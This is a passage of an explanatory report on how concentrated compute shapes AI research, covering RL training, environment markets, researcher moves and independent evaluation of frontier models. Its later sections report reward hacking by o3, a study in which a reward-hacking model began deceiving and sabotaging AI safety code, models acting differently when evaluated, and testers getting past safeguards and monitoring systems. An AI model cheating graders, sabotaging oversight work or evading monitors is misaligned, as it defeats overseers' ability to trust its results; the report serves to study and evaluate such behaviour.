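JustRL shows that a university-led project with 32 GPUs can train for about as long as ProRL did. But JustRL reports accuracy on single attempts, which cannot show whether the model learned to solve new problems. Most groups would lack the computing power for a larger model, a second run with another seed or a run ten times as long. If some abilities appear only after such runs, outsiders will learn of them only if a company trains the model and releases it.

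### Random rewards

Outside researchers also found that some apparent progress in RL was limited to one family of models. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded models at random instead of for correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

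A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so updates that make an answer more likely and updates that make it less likely should cancel out on average. One explanation for the gains from random rewards is that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code, which helps with mathematics.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and on AIME 2025 the effect of random rewards largely disappeared. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with false rewards shifts the model towards recalling stored answers. A third group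 objects that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and reports gains from random rewards in some stronger models outside the Qwen family.

Fully open models made possible a cleaner experiment, which a group with only the final weights could not have run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later. The researchers trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different results, so the difference must have come from the models.

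The finding matters for much low-budget work because many groups use Qwen. A team that tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 could have reported a large improvement that had little to do with its idea. Repeating the experiment on a second model family, with problems published after the models were trained, roughly doubles the computing power needed but guards against this mistake.

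### Dependence on released weights

Almost every experiment described here began with a company's model. ProRL and one of the JustRL models started from a small Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained further, and the other JustRL model started from an NVIDIA model. Pre-training even a small model takes far more computing power than most of these RL runs, so outsiders mostly study the stages that follow it.

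Released weights let outsiders find problems that the developer may not have looked for. The Indian company Gnani.AI adapted a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA model for eight Indian languages. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report that RL improved the model's mathematics, science and instruction following. But on questions about Indian-language texts, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because the rewards did not depend on whether the model answered in the requested language. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this in a separate experiment.

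Companies also decide how much to release. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) notes that many recent releases include only the model after RL, without the starting checkpoint or the RL training problems, so outsiders cannot measure what RL changed. The paper's method recovers some of the missing information. A model gives unusually similar answers to problems it saw during RL, so repeated sampling can reveal whether a test question was among them. If a company releases no weights, outsiders have only its published scores. This is why He and colleagues had to leave gaps in their comparison with BroRL, a successor to ProRL.

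### Research agents

AI agents can now do much of the labour in this kind of research. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and three American universities, asked four Claude Opus 5.5 agents to raise a Qwen model's score on six tasks as far as possible. The model had 4 billion weights and had only been pre-trained. The agents chose the data, wrote training programs and shared results, without research advice from people or help from other models. Each agent had a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

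After 104 hours, the score had risen from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's general-purpose version of the same model, which follows instructions without first reasoning at length, scored 66.5. On a second set of tasks that the agents did not know about, the two models scored 48.2 and 47.9, too close to separate. Alibaba's reasoning version scored much higher, with 80.5 on the first set and 63.0 on the second. The agents' lead also depended on one task, planning actions in a simulated household. Without it, their model trailed the general-purpose version by several points in the team's main evaluation.

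The campaign used 3,086 GPU-hours, worth about $10,800 at $3.49 each, and $1,074 of access to Claude. Compute made up 91% of the cost, so cheaper agents would hardly change the total. The agents spent only about 15 hours reasoning and most of the remaining time waiting for jobs to finish. Four GPUs would need about 32 days for the same work, if the experiments fitted on them. The agents reached a score of about 60 for $2,400, but the next six points cost another $8,000. These figures exclude earlier campaigns that the team used to improve the software.

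For a small group, needing less expertise may matter more than saving on wages, since the agents ran 500 jobs that would otherwise have needed experienced engineers. The agents were less useful for finding new ideas. All four chose the same public dataset within the first hour, combined known methods and soon dropped the few alternatives they tried. They checked the format and difficulty of their training data but rarely checked whether the answers were correct, so a person would still have to check the answers.

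## How does control of compute shape what AI systems learn to do?

Outside groups can train small models on any tasks they like, but a few companies choose the training tasks for the most capable models. Control of compute may also give these companies wider influence over research. They set the scale at which others have to compete, they attract researchers, and they can keep their results private. The evidence is most direct for the choice of tasks, and much of the rest is correlational. Rivals have also weakened the leading companies' control by copying them quickly.

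### Buying tasks and rewards

In RL, a model improves at whatever its graders reward, so a developer needs a large supply of tasks and ways to score them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs, smaller AI developers and start-ups that build RL environments. They describe one environment, a copy of Excel, in which the model has to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. A grader then compares the result with a reference solution.

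Labs started with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The interviewees reported strong growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. A founder said labs look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a similar preference in GDPval, OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose the occupations from sectors that each make up over 5% of the economy.

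The interviews and an earlier SemiAnalysis report give these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200–2,000 |
| One very complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Training on a task usually costs more than buying it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering tasks, estimates that labs use about $2,400 of compute per task. For 10,000 tasks:

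- buying them: 10,000 × $200–2,000 = $2–20 million
- training on them: 10,000 × $2,400 = $24 million

At $2 per GPU-hour, JustRL used about $1.36 of compute per mathematics problem to train each model. Its models were small and its problems needed no simulated software, so this figure is only loosely comparable to the cost of training on office tasks. Still, a university given 10,000 office tasks for free could not afford to train on them as intensively as a frontier lab does.

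Exclusive deals keep some tasks away from everyone but the buyer. An exclusive deal earns a vendor as much as four or five ordinary sales. Kourabi and Patel report that almost all vendors focus on one to three customers. A vendor with so few customers has good reason to sell exclusively. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and gives it an exclusive contract.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, but the company may have spent much less. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be under $500 million. Wing VC is an interested party, as *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026)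 names it as an investor in an environment maker, alongside insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Even $1 billion would be at most a ninth of Anthropic's annualized spending on research compute in the first half of 2026.

Vendors have kept expanding into office work. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes how Ooak, a Paris company, licenses emails, chats and project files from about 70 organisations and turns them into environments for American labs. Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal. The $100 million figure is its average monthly revenue over two months, multiplied by 12. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that micro1, another training company, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

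What a model learns depends on the reward as well as the task. In Gnani.AI's experiments, a model drifted into English when the rewards ignored language, which is stronger evidence than any interview that the grader shapes behaviour. Many qualities of office work and software are hard to score. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests although some are better engineered. A grader that only runs the tests scores these programs the same.

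Others besides the companies with compute help decide what AI systems learn to do. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write many of the tasks, model solutions and scoring rules, according to Kourabi and Patel. Ooak trains small models on records that no lab has requested, to see whether the records are worth offering. Software owners also have influence. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site. Free material is plentiful for code. One public project extracted 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, and DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same site to train its V3.2 model. There is no public source of that size for company emails and accounts.

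The interviews do not show what labs would have bought without commercial pressure. University groups also do much of their RL on mathematics because the answers are easy to check, so the labs' early demand for mathematics environments could have arisen without a profit motive. The move to office work is better evidence of commercial influence, since office tasks are harder to grade and their environments are expensive to build.

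### Benchmarks and the hardware lottery

Researchers who do not train frontier models still have to compare their methods with those of people who have more compute. Repeated runs made the full Atari benchmark expensive to use, and nearly all the algorithms with complete listed results came from Google or DeepMind. Beyond The Rainbow has since lowered the cost.

Which method performs best can also depend on the scale at which the methods are compared, as it did for some of Khatri and colleagues' training recipes. Groups with large clusters may therefore set a standard that favours methods a small group would have good reason to reject.

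*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named a related problem, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning was held back for decades because CPUs handled the necessary matrix multiplications badly. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change each weight, by 1963, and had combined it with image-processing networks by 1989. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, turned out to handle the multiplications well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

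Hooker suggests that newer ideas may now be losing in the same way. Capsule networks are designed to represent how the parts of an image fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, because chip designers optimised both for matrix multiplication. Hooker does not claim that capsule networks would have succeeded on different hardware, and acknowledges that it is hard to know how any idea would have fared. The examples make it plausible that ideas lose out because they don't suit the available hardware, but they don't show how often this happens.

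In reinforcement learning, GPUs favour simulators of robot physics over games with many special rules, and algorithms that learn from large batches over those that learn from a single stream of experience.

A university with the same GPUs as a large laboratory would face the same bias from the hardware lottery, but large buyers influence the lottery through the chips they pay for. By Hooker's figures, developing a chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. The investment pays off only if the chip stays in use for more than three years, so designers build for models that already have a market.

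This concentration of effort can also help. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that it speeds up work on methods that already run well, as happened with deep learning and GPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for coming chips, which creates a market for those chips. For example, chip makers have begun to support networks in which many weights are zero, while earlier hardware could not take advantage of the zeros.

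### Narrower research topics

If compute steers research, the work of companies might cover fewer topics than that of universities. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on AI papers from a large preprint server. They used software to group the words in the abstracts into 557 topics, then measured how varied the papers were. One of their three measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is

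D = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ

summed over all ordered pairs of different topics. Here pᵢ is the share of topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. Two equally common topics at a distance of 1 give D = 0.5. If one of them grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18.

On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared companies with other organisations by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers from each group. The papers with company authors were less diverse on all three measures, each calculated in three ways. Companies were over-represented in topics such as advertising, recommendation systems and deep RL, and academics in medical imaging, healthcare, and law and ethics.

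The difference was less clear when they compared individual organisations. For 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, they fitted

diversity = α + β₁ · company + β₂ · log(number of papers) + β₃ · year + error

where "company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation. In the basic version, β₁ differed from zero by the usual statistical standard for only two of the nine calculations. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although these individual estimates are very uncertain. Compute could explain why rich universities resemble companies, but so could competition for places at the same conferences. The papers also date from before September 2020, so they miss most research on today's language models.

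Later work suggests a similar pattern but does not establish its cause. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found a growing focus on a limited set of tasks and methods, especially in research by companies or with company partners. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies doing safety research tend to study alignment and pre-release testing, and pay less attention to problems that arise when systems are in use, such as bias. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) treats it as an open question whether company research is less original.

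Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI research, said that many of the researchers interviewed had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the compute or engineers to compete, according to beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities relying on a few cloud providers may drift towards topics that suit those providers' platforms. The paper is a narrative review and did not measure this effect.

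### Researchers who move to industry

Academics who want more compute can also leave for companies that have it. A Chinese news report by 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, lists several American professors who joined AI companies in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who had worked on RL for small open models, went to Google DeepMind on academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who had supervised a student behind the open model Marin 32B, joined Meta. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley said that after using industry's resources, it would be very hard to go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

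Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, pointed to compute, data and the prospect of lucrative share listings as attractions drawing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited academics at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their later papers tended to be less novel and influential. The data covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). But companies may hire people just after their best work, in which case their next papers would probably have less impact wherever they worked. Companies may also keep their most important findings out of journals. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved permanently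 to industry filed 530% more patents a year while writing fewer papers, so some of their work evidently went into patents instead.

A working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian goes further, claiming that large firms sometimes hire leading researchers to keep them from competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch Em All* casts doubt on this explanation. If firms are trying to hoard talent, they do not always succeed. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in a single month. Such moves spread knowledge among well-equipped companies without returning it to universities.

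### Results that stay private

A company that pays for an experiment can keep the result private. Developers withhold the training code for most notable models, and in RL they also keep the tasks secret. Ooak's chief executive told Shao that labs tell Ooak only what it needs to know. A request for a certain kind of data could show competitors where a lab is trying to improve. According to Kourabi and Patel, when Meta absorbed much of Scale AI, a large data supplier, several other labs mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta would not learn what data they wanted.

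Without the list of tasks a model was trained on, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has a general skill or has practised something very similar. They may also use scarce compute on ideas that a company has already found not to work. Nobody can count unpublished experiments, so nobody knows how much outsiders lose. Companies do share some of their work. ByteDance helped publish DAPO's code and data, Khatri and colleagues' study came largely from Meta, and the start-up Prime Intellect runs a public hub for RL environments.

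### Half of the world's compute

The companies that train the leading models do not control most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power they could use at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100:

| User | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
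| World total in operation | 12–16 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20–30% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their frontier labs probably used only half of that, because cloud customers and recommendation systems used the rest. The five developers together therefore probably had less than half of the world total. Epoch AI describes these estimates as tentative, and the world total depends on how long new chips take to install.

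The remainder runs other companies' language models, recommendation systems, video generators and much else, and little of it is available to academics. Even if each GPU in Harvard's Kempner cluster counts as an H100, the cluster has less than 0.01% of the world total, and OpenAI had about 1,500 times as much as the cluster. The estimate is therefore better evidence of competition between companies than of opportunities for universities.

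The leaders' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and both growth rates continued:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because chip production may limit how fast the two companies can grow.

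A lab can control computing power without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Labs that rent chips decide what to train on them, but depend on suppliers that often develop their own models.

### Followers and falling prices

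A lead in compute gives only temporary control if others can soon reach the same abilities for less. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year. The estimate concerns the price of using a model, such as the cost of answering one science question, so training costs may not have fallen as fast. But much of the time in RL on language models goes to generating answers, so cheaper answers should also lower the cost of those experiments.

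Developers behind the leaders save money by reusing published methods or training on a leader's output. Anthropic says MiniMax trained on Claude's output. These developers can also buy the same training tasks the leaders use. Kourabi and Patel believe that the data company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that RL environments contributed greatly to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. The coding-software companies Cursor and Windsurf have trained competitive models on data from their own users, without a frontier lab's resources. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the best closed ones at months.

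Copying does less to diversify what models learn. When a follower buys the same office tasks as a leader or trains on the leader's answers, it reproduces the leader's priorities as well as its abilities. Kourabi and Patel directly connect companies' claims about better spreadsheets and presentations to RL on office tasks. A second company with the same skills gives customers a choice of supplier, but it does not add training on tasks that neither company thought worth buying.

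### Control over systems and over ideas

Companies control the most capable systems much more than they control ideas about how to train them. They build nearly all the notable models, but companies working alone write few of the most-cited papers. University researchers have far less compute than a frontier lab, yet they helped create DAPO and began the dispute over whether RL teaches language models anything new. However, they cannot check for themselves whether an idea still works at the largest scale, or make a frontier lab adopt their results.

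Open-weight models have already been through the expensive first stage of training, so outsiders can choose what to train them to do next. Gnani.AI could work on Indian languages without waiting for a frontier lab to prioritize them, but it depended on NVIDIA releasing the weights.

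## Can independent evaluators judge systems they could not have trained?

Independent evaluators, who do not work for the developer, can test how a finished model behaves even if they could not have trained it. To find out why it behaves that way, they need their own computing cluster or access to the developer's.

### Four jobs and their costs

| Job | What the evaluator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
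| Test a finished model's behaviour | Permission to use the model, and money to pay for its answers | $15,000 for 30,000 short attempts |
| Examine its weights | The weights, and enough chip memory to run the model | More than one eight-GPU H800 server for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Repeat its training | The starting model, the tasks, graders and code, and a cluster | 101,376 H800 GPU-hours for the RL in R1-Zero |
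| Find which training choice caused a behaviour | The same materials, and compute for several runs | About 608,000 H800 GPU-hours for six runs of that size |

Behaviour tests become expensive when the misbehaviour is rare. An evaluator who makes n attempts and never sees the misbehaviour can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts. At 50,000 tokens per attempt and an assumed $10 per million tokens, the test costs $15,000. If each attempt is a long software task that uses a million tokens, the test costs $300,000.

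The result also applies only to situations like those in the test. Models can behave differently when they notice that someone is evaluating them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The paper cites earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI on this point.

Researchers who examine a model's weights record the numbers that pass through the network, or change some of them to see what happens. A developer that only sells answers over the internet does not provide these numbers.

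Repeating the training shows whether the published method produces the published result, as the developers of Leela Zero did for AlphaGo Zero. Finding a cause takes more runs, with versions that differ in one choice, such as the grader. For two versions with three seeds each, at the size of R1-Zero:

2 × 3 × 101,376 = 608,256 GPU-hours

An experiment that needs about 600,000 GPU-hours would cost about $1.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and would take more than 17 years on four GPUs. Using a smaller model would cost less, but the result might not hold for the large one.

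### Reward hacking seen from outside

Reward hacking means that a system satisfies the grader without doing the task. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher than human players.

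Outside evaluators can detect cheating in language models they did not train. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which was to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already computed and returned it as its own. On a separate set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. METR could change the instructions and count how often o3 cheated, but it could not retrain o3 with different graders to learn what had taught it to cheat.

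In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by RL on coding tasks that they knew it could exploit, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and sabotage in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

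The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. An outsider with only the finished model could have measured the sabotage but could not have shown that changing the training instructions would prevent most of it.

Evaluators can answer some questions from checkpoints without a new training run. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asks for. Evaluators can compare a series of checkpoints to see when such a change appeared, but this comparison is weaker evidence of the cause, because the model trains on many tasks with many graders between checkpoints.

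### Does scrutiny need compute or access?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute gap weakens scrutiny of AI. Academics build few of the largest models, and companies release less of what others need to study them. Companies do test their own systems, and they can watch how a product behaves with large numbers of users, which academics usually cannot do. But Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have enough reason to look for every fault. Customers cannot easily judge the risks, so they may not reward a safer product. Regulators have the same difficulty when they write rules. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society as a whole. A company that spends longer on testing may also lose the market to a faster rival.

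Academics have less money at stake than industry researchers and more reason to publish bad news. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. One of its Google authors reportedly lost their job afterward. The case supports their point about independence better than their point about compute, since the paper was a critique and needed no large training run. Their evidence shows a decline in academic model-building, but they infer the effect on scrutiny without measuring it directly.

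The main reply is that evaluators need access to models more than they need compute. For example, Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that even training a model of this kind could cost too much for an academic project. Yet in 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, about 3% of the total, studied BERT models or experimented with them. The more recent dispute over sharpening also began with academic tests of released models.

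Besiroglu and colleagues accept much of this reply. They recommend audits by outside organisations and structured access, in which a developer lets approved researchers use a model under controls without handing it over. OpenAI also supports outside tests, which its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes as a protection against blind spots.

Access can replace compute only if the developer has already done the relevant run or is willing to do it. If nobody has trained a model with a different grader, there are no records of what would have happened. Besiroglu and colleagues leave open how much an approved researcher should be able to modify a model, and the answer determines whether structured access can answer questions about causes. Marciniak asks whether universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

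### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model to test or documents to review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text the models write while working towards an answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

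Closer access has already helped evaluators find faults. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team that will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

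Developers can redact much of the evidence behind an independent evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. In the exercise with four companies earlier that year, METR had reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

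Readers still learned something they could not have found out alone. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Checking this required access to a document and very little compute.

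In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the terms of Transluce's agreement in full.

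| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Publishes under OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report; OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
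| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay can prevent misuse of a newly discovered weakness, but customers may use the model for longer without knowing about the problem.

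METR's project comes closest to an outside investigation of RL at full scale. METR can sample checkpoints from a training run, read recorded attempts from training and tests, and study the records of OpenAI's monitoring system. It sets its own priorities within that run. A small group could not afford to produce such records. The records could show which tasks rewarded cheating and when the cheating spread, but proving a cause would still require new training runs.

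### What remains independent?

In all these arrangements, the developer supplies the model and decides how much of it the evaluators see. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, but OpenAI pays for the compute, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It keeps editorial control of its report, can use some of its own tests, and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The committee oversees OpenAI but is part of its governance.

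Apollo's pilot soon led to a dispute about scope. Its team of six was to spend four months assessing training, testing and internal use. In early December Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at another group, Nightingale, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. More compute would not help Apollo here, because it could only run more tests on the part it can see and would learn little about the rest of the training.

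Some critics doubt that the arrangements are independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties to AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic gave details of METR's access, but the right to publish without a veto does not resolve the objection about authority.

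Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion, which suggests Goodfire wants to remain a separate company.

The companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anthropic says that publishing certain information could help malicious actors, and that details of compute and training are commercially sensitive. But outsiders need those details to judge how RL shaped a model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

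The evaluators' best protection is the right to describe what they could not see or publish. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot. Apollo cannot publish a statement by an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Readers then know how far to trust a conclusion, but they still cannot check it.

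This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ordinary science, another group could study the same data and reach a different view, but here it would first need Anthropic's permission. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If evaluators publish their questions and scoring rules, other groups can repeat a behaviour test on a released model, but not on an internal-only one. Transluce may not publish its results on an internal-only model.

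### Government evaluators

A government can fund evaluators without company money. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's staff found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. One attack took about ten minutes of expert work, while an attack on a model released six months later took more than seven hours. This kind of testing requires skilled staff and access to the models, but it doesn't require evaluators to train a model themselves.

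The institute has also run a controlled experiment on pre-training, though at a scale far below that of a frontier model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), its researchers and the nonprofit EleutherAI trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. The models that had not seen the documents were much harder to teach the subject later.

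Public funding does not guarantee access to company models. The British government set up the institute without a legal power to demand access, so it depends on voluntary agreements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the British and American institutes, as well as METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It gave outside testers early checkpoints of o3 and the versions it was considering for release. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Companies cannot revoke this power, but even a regulator with the code would need a large cluster to repeat the training.

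### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers work outside frontier labs and depend on what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Scores that year ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

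In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero on a question about how it acquires training data. The company had listed public information, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from this list about whether o3 practised a certain kind of task or which graders scored its attempts.

Testers may also face legal risks. Marciniak notes that a developer's terms of service can determine what research is allowed and when the company may suspend an account. Tests for dangerous behaviour often involve asking a model for things the terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks companies to promise that they will not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, or suspend those researchers' accounts. Suspension may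 be the more immediate problem because it ends the research at once.

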